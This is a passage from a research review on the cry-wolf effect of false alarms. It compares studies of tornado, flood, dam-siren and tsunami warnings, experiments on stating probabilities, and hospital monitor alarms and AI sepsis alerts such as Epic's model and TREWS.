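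Ripberger and colleagues found that residents' perceptions depend partly on the actual record. Infrequent feedback could explain why Lim and colleagues found no effect of the actual false alarm ratio, but it makes Trainor and colleagues' result harder to explain, because their respondents appeared to act on a ratio they could not report. People may pick up habits from neighbors or local experience without ever estimating the ratio, but none of these researchers tested that.

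### Why the results conflict

The null result in Lim and colleagues' paper doesn't seem to be an accident of a small sample. For a false alarm ratio 10 points higher, the coefficients in Trainor and colleagues' paper give a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 29% lower odds of taking action. The equivalent intervals from Lim and colleagues run from 3% lower to 15% higher in one pair of surveys and from 6% lower to 13% higher in the other. These barely touch Trainor and colleagues' interval, so the two studies, taken at face value, disagree.

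However, Trainor and colleagues' estimate is less precise than it appears. Their 804 respondents lived in only 17 places, one for each weather event, and everyone in the same county had the same false-alarm ratio. Any other difference among those places could have produced the result. The events ranged from false alarms in Tulsa and Denver to violent tornadoes in Kansas and Oklahoma, and the regression did not control for their severity.

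The county's false-alarm ratio was a three-year average that included the year of the event, which adds to the problem. A real tornado during the event would lower the ratio and also give people a stronger reason to shelter, because they could see the storm or hear about the damage. A false alarm would raise the ratio and give people less reason to shelter. Some of the apparent cry-wolf effect could have arisen this way even if past false alarms influenced no one.

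Lim and colleagues' surveys avoid that problem but depend on memory. The researchers asked whether people had acted after an alert about a past tornado, without limiting the question to recent ones. People may forget warnings they ignored or remember themselves as more careful than they were. These errors could hide real differences between counties.

Regional differences could matter as well. False alarm ratios in the Southeast were so high that about 30% of Lim and colleagues' participants lived in counties where every tornado warning over five years had been false. Compliance might drop as the ratio rises from 50% to 80% and then level off, in which case surveys in the Southeast would hardly detect the drop. Or people there may take warnings seriously because they remember the tornadoes of April 27, 2011, which killed 252 people in Alabama. The technology had also changed. Trainor and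 colleagues finished their interviews before phone alerts and social media became common sources of warnings.

The results for perceived false alarms have a different weakness, because sheltering may affect how many false alarms people remember. A family that spends half an hour in a closet will probably remember that no tornado came better than a family that slept through the same warning. People who shelter more often would then report more false alarms, as Lim and colleagues found, even if false alarms never encouraged anyone to shelter. Their participants who rated alerts as more accurate were also more likely to have acted, yet ratings of accuracy and of false alarms were almost unrelated. This would make sense if people who pay close attention to warnings tend to give high ratings on both.

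The same problem could produce the opposite result in Ripberger and colleagues' survey, because someone who already distrusts the Weather Service may assume that it makes many errors. Trainor and colleagues acknowledge that trust and perceived false alarms probably influence each other. A one-time survey can't separate one effect from the other, so perceived false alarms are poor evidence for or against a cry-wolf effect.

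Better evidence would come from recording what people do as warnings arrive, over several years and in many counties. Bewley and colleagues found in 2025 that the Weather Service had no data on how the public responds to its messages, and officials said it lacked the staff and money to measure its direct effect. The Service was planning a survey of emergency managers and other partners, but Bewley and colleagues judged that the proposed questions would not show how the public responds. They recommended a proper assessment, and NOAA agreed.

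Of the four studies, Simmons and Sutter's gives the best reason to worry about a cry-wolf effect, and Lim and colleagues' gives the best reason to think the worry is exaggerated. Most of the evidence is compatible with a modest effect but not with a collapse in compliance, because many people still take shelter where nearly all warnings are false.

### Flood warnings in Japan

Research on floods in Japan supports the idea that residents don't track the official false alarm ratio, but suggests the opposite about behavior. *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* combined survey answers from 997 residents of the Kyushu region with the false alarm ratios of their municipalities. Most residents counted a warning as correct if the river reached a hazardous level, overflowed or broke through a levee. The actual ratio was not significantly related to the ratio residents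 perceived, whichever definition of a correct warning they used.

People who perceived more false alarms were less likely to evacuate. Like Lim and colleagues' participants, they tended to feel better after a false alarm, with less sadness and anger, and the link with evacuation was weaker among those who reacted positively. It isn't clear why perceived false alarms went with less action in Kyushu and more in the southeastern US. One possible reason is that evacuating from a flood means leaving home, while sheltering from a tornado can take a few steps, and doubt should deter people more when the response takes more effort. But behavior may be shaping perception here too, since someone who stayed home during a flood warning has a motive to say that the warnings are usually wrong.

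The paper recommends that officials encourage people to treat false alarms as practice. That may be good advice, but it assumes that feeling positive about a false alarm keeps people willing to follow later warnings. People who take floods seriously might simply be both more relieved when one doesn't come and more willing to evacuate the next time.

### False sirens below a dam

Carnation, Washington, is a town of just over 2,000 people downstream from a 200-foot dam. If the dam failed, a 30-foot wave could reach the town, and residents would have an hour at most to leave. In July 2020, the sirens sounded and a recorded voice announced that the dam had failed. A crew working on the warning system had set it off by accident. The sirens blared for more than 40 minutes while traffic jammed the road out of town.

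Nautilus reports that this was the first of eight false alarms in four years. The city declared a state of emergency after the sixth. Each time the siren sounded, Mayor Jim Ribail drove to the evacuation site on high ground and found that "nobody's coming up." Collienne Becker, who had expected to die during the first alarm, said she would now panic but wait to find out whether the danger was real. She leaves town every Wednesday to avoid the siren test.

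This looks like a much clearer cry-wolf effect than anything in the tornado surveys, but the evidence is only a few residents' accounts. Some people may have stayed home because they had quickly learned that an alarm was false, and others may have gone to high ground elsewhere. Kira Avery, who runs the local senior center, said the false alarms had instead left its staff better prepared to evacuate.

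Carnation's siren was easier to distrust than a tornado warning for several reasons. Every alarm outside the weekly tests was false, and everyone in town could hear it and soon learned that nothing had happened. The cause was also a fault in the system rather than a storm that changed course. Even a false tornado warning can seem reasonable because it usually arrives with dark skies and a forecast on television, but the weather in Carnation doesn't show whether a dam upstream has broken.

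Becker's plan to wait resembles what students did in the simulated chemical plant. They coped well with poor alarms because they could check them in seconds, but in Carnation, checking could use up much of the time available to escape. Residents should probably still evacuate at the ninth alarm, even though eight false ones give them good reason to doubt it, because the possible loss is so large. Even if only one alarm in 100 were real, evacuating would make sense as long as the harm it would prevent in a real flood was more than 100 times the burden of evacuating once.

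People can also react to the same false alarm in opposite ways. In January 2018, officials in Hawaii mistakenly sent a phone alert about an incoming ballistic missile and took 38 minutes to correct it. Nautilus describes a later survey in which at least one person said he could never trust the state's emergency agency again, while others said they would be readier to take precautions next time.

### New Zealand's debate on warning fatigue

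New Zealand officials already limit phone alerts because they fear a cry-wolf effect. The National Emergency Management Agency describes the policy in *Official Information Act request relating to impact analysis and fatigue* (2025), a reply to questions about tsunami alerts that had woken people in the middle of the night that July. The agency had issued two alerts, but some phones sounded more than twice. Under the policy, it sends phone alerts only for severe or extreme threats that require action immediately or soon, and only when the danger is already present or more than 50% likely.

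That is a high threshold for a threat to life. Under the cost-loss rule, waiting for a 50% chance of danger makes sense only if the precaution costs half as much as the loss it would prevent. Moving away from a beach for a night costs far less than that. The National Emergency Management Agency justifies the threshold mainly by the risk that more frequent alerts would reduce trust and make people less likely to respond to later ones. It also has other ways to tell people about less certain dangers. But if the cry-wolf effect is small, the agency may be withholding some phone alerts that people would have followed. The agency acknowledges in its advice that the public may also lose patience with missed alerts.

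The argument became more political in April 2026, when forecasters issued a red warning across much of the North Island for the remains of Cyclone Vaianu, whose path and strength were uncertain. Some councils in Hawke's Bay declared emergencies. One mayor refused to join them and suggested the country was becoming "woke" about such declarations. Later in the year, hundreds of people in Wellington evacuated because forecasters expected dangerous waves. The waves arrived, reaching about 10 metres at one buoy, but did limited damage on shore. Commentators asked whether officials had overreacted and whether people would ignore the next warning.

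Eaves, Dyer and Renwick, in *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems*, say that people generally keep responding to warnings if they understand the basis for them. They think the greater danger is a loss of trust in institutions, since critics can present any cautious warning as government overreach. They want agencies to explain what forecasters knew and why officials acted in a published review after each event, and to give communities a say in the thresholds for action.

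Eaves and colleagues are more confident about continued compliance than the studies of tornadoes and floods justify, and their article gives no figures on how New Zealanders responded to later warnings. The case for explaining false alarms is stronger. In Lees and Lee's driving simulator, people kept complying with unnecessary alarms when they could see what had triggered them, and many of Trainor and colleagues' respondents distinguished reasonable warnings from unjustified ones. A public review could help people make that distinction after a storm turns out to be mild. It would help less with a system like Carnation's, where an honest explanation would only confirm that the siren was broken.

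## Giving probabilities instead of bare instructions

An explanation after a false alarm comes too late to help someone decide whether to act on the warning. The warning can instead give the probability from the start, so that a road manager hears "a 30% chance of freezing tonight" rather than "salt the roads". If the night stays warm, that forecast was not wrong, because it also implied a 70% chance of no freeze. People might therefore hold the false alarm against the system less. *Visual Communication of Probabilistic Information to Enhance Decision Support* (Heggli, Hatchett and colleagues) reports that the US National Weather Service is already calling on its regional offices to use more probabilities.

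### Salting roads

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested this with a game about icy roads. The fullest account is in LeClerc's 2014 dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*. The analysis covered 354 students, who each played the manager of a road maintenance company for 60 nights. Every night they saw a forecast of the low temperature and decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 in play money, and not salting on a freezing night brought a $5,000 penalty, so the cost-loss ratio was 20%.

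A control group saw only the temperature forecast. The other students also got advice from a computer aid on whether to salt. The aid advised salting whenever the chance of freezing reached a threshold of 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. About half of the students who got advice also saw the chance of freezing. The table shows the aid's record at each threshold and the average cost of the students' decisions. The number of missed freezes follows from the other counts, since it froze on 18 of the 60 nights.

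| Threshold for advising salt | Nights with advice to salt | False alarms | Freezes missed | False alarm ratio | Cost per night, advice only | Cost per night, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | 68% | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | 64% | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | 60% | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | 53% | $1,042 | $997 |

LeClerc calls the ratio a "false alarm rate". The costs are expected costs, so they don't depend on whether it actually froze. A decision to salt counts as $1,000, and a decision not to salt counts as $5,000 multiplied by that night's chance of freezing.

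LeClerc and Joslyn conclude that very high and very low levels of false alarms both led to worse decisions. The evidence is stronger for very high levels. Students whose aid used the 10% threshold averaged $1,084, the same as the control group, which had no advice. With very few false alarms, decisions were only slightly worse, but compliance clearly fell. Students whose aid used the 40% threshold made choices that matched its advice no more often than the control group's did. They had good reason to ignore the aid, because it missed 11 of the 18 freezes.

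In this study, raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to trust, compliance or the quality of decisions, although some forecasters hope that a small increase will win back trust. Keeping the threshold at 20% and adding the probability cut the average cost from $1,050 to $991 and significantly raised compliance. Trust rose too, though the evidence for that was weaker.

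These gains look less impressive beside two simple strategies. Following the 20% aid every night would have cost $920 on average, so the probability closed a little under half of the gap. Salting every night without looking at the forecast would have cost $1,000, which beats every group that had advice alone. (LeClerc dropped the students who did this from the analysis, suspecting that they were only securing the cash prize.)

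The table also gives little sign that probabilities reduced the harm from false alarms. Lowering the threshold from 20% to 10% raised costs by $34 a night without probabilities and by $37 with them. Probabilities helped by roughly the same amount at every level of false alarms. However, the range of levels was narrow, since more than half of even the best aid's warnings were wrong.

### Advice to depart from the usual choice

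Everyone who saw a probability in the salting game also had advice, so that game can't isolate the effect of the probability. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, separated the two effects. They had 240 students play 100 rounds of a game in which they could lose 100 tokens. Protection cost 25 tokens a round for half the students and 75 for the other half. All knew the chance of loss would average 50% over the game. One group at each price learned nothing more. Before each round, the other groups received the exact chance of loss, a recommendation to pay or take the risk, or both.

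A student who knows only that the average risk is 50% expects to lose 50 tokens a round without protection. The best policy is to pay every time if protection costs 25 and never to pay if it costs 75. Bolton and Katok call this the status quo action. The opposite is the siren action, which makes sense only if a forecast justifies it. When protection costs 75, the siren action is to pay, as with an ordinary warning, but when it costs 25, the siren action is to go without, so the forecast works like an all-clear.

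The table shows how often students took the best action.

| Best action | No forecast | Probability | Recommendation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the risk (status quo, cost 75) | 77% | 81% | 86% | 83% |
| Pay (siren, cost 75) | 22% | 88% | 62% | 82% |
| Pay (status quo, cost 25) | 70% | 78% | 87% | 83% |
| Take the risk (siren, cost 25) | 28% | 94% | 68% | 91% |

Recommendations worked best when they confirmed what students would probably have done anyway. When they called for a different action, students followed them about two times in three, while students who saw the probability instead made the right choice about nine times in ten. Recommendations did worse whether the siren action was the cautious choice or the risky one, so a dislike of risk can't explain the difference.

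Giving both the probability and the recommendation was not the best format in any row, but it was close to the best in all of them. A benchmark in the paper implies that the chances of loss ran evenly from 0% to 100%, in which case the siren action was best in about a quarter of rounds. If the rows are weighted accordingly, giving both did best overall, but only narrowly. Students given both made the best choice 84% of the time, compared with 82% for the probability alone and 81% for the recommendation alone.

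Bolton and Katok attribute the weakness of bare recommendations to the cry-wolf effect. They use "false alarm" more broadly than usual, counting every earlier forecast that pointed to the wrong action in hindsight, including all-clears followed by a loss. Their coefficients imply that each wrong forecast lowered the odds of taking a justified siren action by about 9% among students who saw only recommendations and by about 5% among those who saw probabilities. Earlier wrong forecasts had no clear effect on compliance when the current forecast favored the status quo.

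That asymmetry makes sense because students who stop trusting a forecast do what they would have done without one, which is usually the status quo action. Their distrust therefore does harm only when the forecast supports a different action. Most real warnings are meant to make people interrupt what they are doing, so they are siren forecasts in this sense.

False alarms reduce trust in bare recommendations more because bare recommendations hide how close the decision was. When protection cost 75 tokens, the advice was to pay whether the chance of loss was 76% or 99%. At 76%, no loss follows about one time in four. A student who had seen the 76% could expect that, but one who had seen only "take the cost" couldn't tell whether the forecast was bad or just unlucky.

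The recommendations to pay were also much more accurate than most of the warnings described so far. If the chances of loss were evenly distributed, about seven in eight of these recommendations were right, yet students ignored more than a third of them. It isn't clear how far the result applies to tornado warnings or sepsis alerts, most of which are false. A bare instruction overstates the certainty of those warnings far more, so giving a probability would correct a larger error, but the probability would be low and may not persuade anyone to act.

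A second study, with 118 students at a Texas university, tested whether an explanation could replace the probability. Some students read exactly how the computer compared the cost of protection with the expected loss before making a recommendation. The explanation slightly weakened the cry-wolf effect but did not significantly increase compliance. Adding the probability increased compliance with siren forecasts, but also made students somewhat less likely to take the status quo action when that was best. The weak effect of the explanation is a reason not to expect too much from describing the method in advance, though the New Zealand researchers want agencies to give a different kind of explanation, after a particular event.

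### Odds that are wrong

Giving a probability excuses a false alarm only if the probability is accurate. If the danger occurs after only 30% of a forecaster's "80%" warnings, people will eventually notice, and the stated number may make the error more obvious.

*False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) tested forecasts of this kind in the game of ten simulated seasons that Nautilus described. All 2,000 UK participants saw a stated chance of an extreme season and got a warning when that chance was 60% or higher. One group got accurate forecasts, and another got forecasts that showed true chances of 15% to 40% as 60% to 85%. Over the first nine seasons, about 58% of the second group's warnings were false, compared with 25% of the first group's.

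In the tenth season, every group got accurate forecasts. After a warning, people used to accurate forecasts offered an average of 330 of their 500 points for protection, and those used to false alarms offered 305. More than doubling the false alarm ratio therefore reduced offers by about 8%. People used to false alarms still offered more when the stated chance was higher, and their offers rose about as steeply as the accurate group's. The cry-wolf effect was much smaller than the effect of the stated odds.

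The damage did not fade, though, as false alarms in the first three seasons reduced offers in the tenth about as much as recent ones did. Because everyone saw probabilities, the experiment can't show whether the probabilities kept the damage small.

Forecasters also worry about losing trust when they revise a forecast. Burgeno and Joslyn (2020), in *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*, compared how revisions and errors affect trust in three experiments with nearly 700 students. The students advised schools on whether to close for snow, using forecasts issued two days and one day ahead. Revising the forecast lowered trust, but less than getting it wrong did. In the first experiment, revisions lowered trust by 0.14 points on a six-point scale and errors lowered it by 0.42. In the third, which matched the size of the revisions and errors most carefully, the drops were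 about 0.35 and 0.45.

A forecaster who keeps an outdated number to look consistent therefore probably loses more than they gain. The students also put far more weight on the newer forecast than on the older one, and when the two differed, they seemed to take the change as a sign of uncertainty. In the second experiment, they closed schools slightly more often after a revision.

Half of the students in the first experiment also saw the chance of six or more inches of snow, which ranged from 30% to 60%. But that much snow fell half the time, whatever the stated chance, and the probabilities had no significant effect. *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users’ Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2023) repeated the task with 398 students and forecasts from a real storm, and adjusted the probabilities to match how often heavy snow fell. Probabilities then raised trust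 from 3.82 to 3.99 and slightly improved decisions, and each inch of error reduced trust a little less. These benefits are small. The forecasts also differed in other ways between the two experiments, so the more accurate probabilities may not be the only reason for the change.

An AI system's risk score can look like a probability without being one. In the Boston study, about one in seven patients with an Epic score of 25 or more had sepsis, so a nurse who read the score as a percentage would have overestimated the danger. A hospital that wants to show probabilities has to calculate them from its own patients' data.

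### The case for and against stating the odds

The experiments probably understate how much probabilities help outside the laboratory, where people face different costs and risks. LeClerc, like Bolton and Katok, gave everyone in a group the same costs and losses, so a single recommendation could be right for all of them. Rapid fluids, by contrast, were far more dangerous for the dialysis patient in Nevada than for most people with suspected sepsis. An alert that gives a 15% chance of sepsis lets a nurse weigh that chance against the danger of treating a particular patient, whereas a bare instruction to start treatment doesn't account for how that danger differs between patients.

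People can misread probabilities and still do better with them than without them. Misreading is the usual objection to giving probabilities, and it has some support. Bolton and Katok's students knew the exact chance of loss and still chose wrongly in about a fifth of the rounds where the status quo was the better choice. In Hembach-Stunden and colleagues' experiment, people who got a warning mostly offered less for protection than the stated odds justified. *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* compared five ways of showing the odds with the Weather Service's usual warning, which gives none. Showing the odds improved people's understanding of how likely a tornado was.

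Low probabilities are a more serious problem, because severe dangers can justify action even when they are unlikely. In earlier versions of the salting game, the penalty was $6,000, so salting was worthwhile once the chance of freezing reached 17%. When the chance was between 17% and 23%, students who saw the probability salted less than students who saw only the temperature. LeClerc also cites research in which people treated probabilities near zero as no risk. Leaving Carnation could make sense even at a 1% chance of a dam failure, but many people would probably read that figure as a reason to stay.

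One possible remedy is to say how much more likely the danger is than usual. LeClerc gives the example of smoking. By one estimate, a smoker's risk of lung cancer is about 1.25%, which sounds small, but it is almost six times a nonsmoker's risk. However, medical research has found that such comparisons can make people too cautious, so a warning that relies on them could lead to the unnecessary precautions that stating the odds was supposed to prevent.

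Pairing the number with an instruction seems safer. In the earlier salting games, advice alone was mostly useless, and students abandoned it after an average of only three nights. But it did prompt them to take precautions when the probability was low, which is where the number alone did harm. A warning such as "There is a 20% chance of freezing, and that is high enough to salt" gives people an instruction and prepares them for the four nights in five when it doesn't freeze.

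Some warnings leave no time to weigh a probability. A tornado can arrive within minutes of the warning, and a siren can't convey a percentage. None of these experiments penalized people for thinking slowly or gave them other urgent work, so they can't show whether a probability would help or distract someone in a hurry. For the most urgent alarms, a plain instruction is probably better. People could learn beforehand how often the alarm is right and why it is worth obeying anyway. But the small effect of Bolton and Katok's explanation suggests that this would only partly make up for leaving out the number.

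## Hospital monitor alarms and AI sepsis alerts

Hospital bedside monitors give nurses alarms all day, with no probability attached. They track readings such as heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen, and sound an alarm when a reading crosses a set limit or the software detects an abnormal heart rhythm. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, during March 2013. The units had 77 beds and treated 461 patients that month.

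The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 (15%) made a sound. That is 187 audible alarms a day for each occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes.

Four nurse scientists then checked all 12,671 alarms of six kinds that signal a dangerous or abnormal heart rhythm. They compared each alarm with the full recording of the patient's heart signals and, when needed, with blood pressure and oxygen readings. They judged 88.8% of the alarms false.

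| Alarm | Number | Share false |
|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation (the heart quivers and pumps no blood) | 158 | 32% |
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular tachycardia (a fast abnormal rhythm) | 3,861 | 87% |
| Pause (three seconds without a beat) | 2,239 | 88% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm (a slower abnormal rhythm) | 4,361 | 95% |
| Ventricular bradycardia (a very slow abnormal rhythm) | 1,260 | 97% |

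One patient, whose weak heart signal the software kept misreading, set off 45% of these alarms, so the average depends heavily on that patient. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were too.

Many of the true alarms were nuisance alerts. Guidelines advise against treating ventricular tachycardia in the hospital unless it lasts at least 30 seconds. Of the 3,861 alarms for it, 502 were true. One patient accounted for 334 of those, and an implanted device ended each episode without help. Of the other 168, only 12 were for episodes that lasted 30 seconds or more, or about one in 320 of all the ventricular tachycardia alarms. But all 12 marked life-threatening events, and five of the six patients who had them died, so a hospital can't simply switch the alarm off.

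Some of the excess alarms were avoidable. One patient with a persistent irregular heartbeat set off an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days, largely because their heart rate stayed near the hospital's alarm limit of 130 beats a minute and nobody raised the limit. For two-thirds of patients with pacemakers, nobody had turned on the monitor's pacemaker setting.

Schondelmeyer and colleagues (2018) found that a quarter of the monitored beds at five children's hospitals produced 61% to 71% of the alarms, depending on the type of unit. A nurse can therefore learn to doubt one patient's monitor and still trust the one in the next room.

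### Slower responses after more alarms

Hospitals began to take alarm fatigue more seriously after a widely reported death in 2010. Drew and colleagues recount that the patient's monitor gave several alarms for a low heart rate before the patient's heart stopped, and that nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

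One death doesn't show how common the problem is. In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) looked for it by filming nurses at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. They recorded 210 hours of video of 36 nurses caring for 40 children, half in intensive care and half on a general ward. When a potentially critical type of alarm sounded with no clinician present, they timed how long the nurse took to enter the room or look in through a window or door. They also counted how many of the same child's alarms in the previous two hours had needed no action, whether they were false alarms or nuisance alerts.

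In intensive care, only 12.9% of the alarms about a child's condition required any action, compared with 1.0% on the ward. The table shows how many minutes passed before nurses had responded to half of the alarms and to 90% of them.

| Alarms needing no action in previous two hours | Intensive care: half | Intensive care: 90% | Ward: half | Ward: 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 1.6 | 18.6 | 9.8 | 25.0 |
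| 30 to 79 | 6.3 | 22.5 | 11.6 | 44.6 |
| 80 or more | 16.0 | 32.0 | 8.3 | 63.8 |

In intensive care, the typical response took ten times as long after a child's monitor had produced 80 or more of these alarms as after fewer than 30. On the ward, the typical response was no slower after 80 alarms, but the slowest tenth of responses took more than an hour. Ward nurses seem to have answered some alarms as promptly as before and left others much longer. The responses of participants in Getty's laboratory split somewhat similarly, into a fast cluster and a slow one.

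Bonafide and colleagues say their results are consistent with alarm fatigue, but they do not claim that the earlier alarms caused the delays. They had too few nurses and patients to adjust for how sick each child was or how busy each nurse was. Only 27 of the timed alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward came after 80 or more alarms that needed no action. The nurses also knew they were on camera, although only four of the 36 said this made them respond faster.

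The longer response times don't necessarily reflect worse care, either. Bonafide and colleagues selected alarms to time based on their type, regardless of whether the child was in trouble, and very few of the alarms needed action. A nurse who has gone to the same bed several times and found a loose sensor has good reason to expect the same thing next time. Slower responses based on this kind of evidence about one patient would produce the same table.

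### A larger study that found no short-term effect

The same group then filmed 100 children and 38 nurses for 551 hours and used statistical models that could account for several influences at once. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that this time, the number of recent alarms that needed no action was unrelated to how quickly nurses responded.

Response times did vary with other factors. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that nurses took a little over a minute to respond to alarms for lethal heart rhythms, compared with about ten minutes for other alarms. Nurses took roughly twice as long to respond when a parent was present, according to the news service HealthDay. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's own summary, *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, adds that nurses were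 faster when they had only one patient, had less than a year of experience, or had already responded to an alarm from the same child.

Most of this looks like sensible triage. A lethal rhythm can't wait, and a parent in the room will usually call for help if a child turns blue. Nurses also seem to have guessed well. They took about seven minutes on average to respond to an alarm, but less than a minute when it needed action. Bonafide told HealthDay that nurses were "overall doing a great job predicting which alarms were going to be ..."

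No child came to harm because of a slow response, which is encouraging, but there were few cases to judge from. Only about half of 1% of the more than 11,000 alarms, or around 55, needed action. If nurses dangerously delayed one in 20 responses to such alarms, a sample of 55 could still contain no example.

Response times rose by about 15% with each hour of a nurse's shift, which compounds to more than double over six hours. Tiredness or accumulated work is a more likely cause than triage, since there is no obvious reason for an alarm in the eighth hour to matter less than one in the second.

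Bonafide and colleagues suggest that exposure to alarms over months or years may slow nurses more than exposure over two hours. Their study couldn't test this well because all the nurses worked in one unit, with similar alarms. New nurses responded faster, which fits the idea, but they may also be less sure which alarms they can safely ignore. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, a survey of 70 nurses at a German hospital, found no significant difference in self-reported alarm fatigue between nurses who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. This gives the idea little support, though with so few nurses, the survey could have missed a real difference. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that nobody has established how strongly the number of alarms affects alarm fatigue, and that researchers don't agree on how to measure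 alarm fatigue.

### Nurses who stay away on purpose

Response rates alone can make good nursing look like neglect. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses failed to respond to nearly 70% of alarms* describes a study on a general ward of a large children's hospital, where observers shadowed nine nurses and asked them to think aloud about each alarm. The nurses noticed 45 alarms from outside the patient's room and did not go in for 30 of them. The article reports that nurses decided not to respond to 67% of alarms, but that figure covers only these 45.

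When nurses stayed out of the room, it was usually because a relative or another clinician was with the child, the alarm had stopped quickly, or they had just checked on the child. Going in would seldom have led to treatment. Observers recorded 207 responses, most of them to alarms that sounded while the nurse was already in the room, and only 14 led to a clinical intervention such as suctioning a child's airway or adjusting the oxygen.

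An editorial on MDedge, a medical news site, points out that nine nurses and 45 alarms are too few to generalize from. It also notes that asking people to explain a decision may make them think harder about it than they normally would.

The larger gap concerns alarms that nobody talked about. For 17 of the 19 sessions, the researchers also had the monitors' records, which listed 483 alarms. The observers had noted responses to only 175. The other 308 had no recorded response, and no one knows why. Some nurses couldn't have heard the alarm because they were behind a door in another patient's room. Others may have stopped noticing. If these nurses had alarm fatigue, it would be among these 308 alarms, because people can't give a reason for ignoring a sound they didn't notice.

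A nurse who is triaging delays only when she has a reason to think a particular alarm can wait. Fatigue should slow responses to all alarms, including important ones. By that test, nurses in the larger Philadelphia study were mostly triaging, with some fatigue late in the shift. The 2010 death looks like a case of fatigue, since the staff didn't remember the alarms and hadn't decided to set them aside.

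Triage also depends on information from outside the alarm. A nurse who knows that a parent is at the bedside has an easy substitute for walking down the hall, much as the students in the simulated chemical plant could open an image. A hospital that moved the same alarms to a remote monitoring room would lose that advantage, even if the share of false alarms stayed the same.

### Trying to improve responses

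Drew and colleagues think better software could remove many false alarms. Their monitors recorded seven heart signals for each patient, and one clean signal was sometimes enough to show that an apparent emergency was only the patient brushing their teeth. They also suggest letting hospitals add a short delay before some alarms sound. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* reports that 87% of the 565,413 alarms recorded in a Kenyan newborn unit lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second delay would have silenced most of them, but staff would have had half a minute's less notice when a baby's oxygen really was falling.

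Reducing alarms is useful only if nurses respond better to those that remain. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* measured how intensive care nurses responded to alarms before and after they began using a manual on handling them. A response was effective if the nurse checked the alarm, interpreted the patient's signs, and then dealt with the cause or told a doctor. The share of alarms that received an effective response rose from 38.9% to 46.9%.

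This improvement is real but modest, since more than half of the alarms still got an ineffective response. The measure is also strict. It counts ignoring an alarm or responding late as ineffective, so a nurse who stayed away because a doctor was already at the bedside could have counted as a failure. Because the manual also advised nurses on handling alarms, the gain may have come more from training than from any recovery of trust in the monitors.

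### The first Epic sepsis model

Sepsis alerts are harder to check than monitor alarms because nobody can rule out sepsis just by looking at a patient. A nurse can see within seconds that a child's oxygen sensor has slipped off, but checking a sepsis alert may take blood tests and hours of waiting.

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, Andrew Wong and other researchers published a test of it covering 38,455 hospitalizations. According to the review *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Staff would therefore have had to check about eight flagged patients to find each case. The model raised no alert for 83% of patients without sepsis, which implies that it flagged about 18% of all patients.

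Epic had reported much better performance, with an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC, the usual measure, is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A useless model scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, published in March 2026, pooled outside tests covering 922,754 patients and found an AUROC of 0.65.

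Some of the model's correct alerts may have given doctors no new information. The first version used antibiotic orders as an input, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics could raise the patient's score. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) reports that the model identified high-risk patients 87% of the time overall, but only 53% of the time on data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. An alert that arrives after the doctor has diagnosed sepsis is a nuisance alert, even though an accuracy test counts it as correct.

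Mirugwe also writes that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, and blames alert fatigue and the burden on staff as much as the model. The 13% figure deserves caution because Mirugwe supports it with a 2024 comparison of early warning scores, and doesn't name the health system or say what counted as acknowledging an alert.

### Why clinicians answered TREWS

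A sepsis system at Johns Hopkins got a very different reception. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, or TREWS, screened 469,419 patient encounters at five hospitals between April 2018 and March 2020. It flagged 31,591 of them (6.7%), including 82% of the encounters that researchers later classified as sepsis. A doctor or another senior clinician could open each alert, see the reasons for it and record whether the patient had sepsis.

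Clinicians recorded a judgment for 89% of flagged patients, and for 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the patients they evaluated. They confirmed 71% of the evaluated alerts for patients whom the researchers later classified as having sepsis, and the published counts imply that they confirmed only about a quarter of the rest. About 27% of the evaluated patients had sepsis by that classification, compared with about half of those whose alerts clinicians confirmed.

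But clinicians also declined to confirm 29% of the alerts for patients who did have sepsis. They were more likely to dismiss these correct alerts when the patient lacked typical symptoms, was severely ill in other ways, or was flagged in the evening or at night. An early alert is most useful before the signs are obvious, so clinicians dismissed some of the alerts that could have helped most. Some dismissals may have been correct at the time, though, because clinicians were judging whether the patient had sepsis at that moment.

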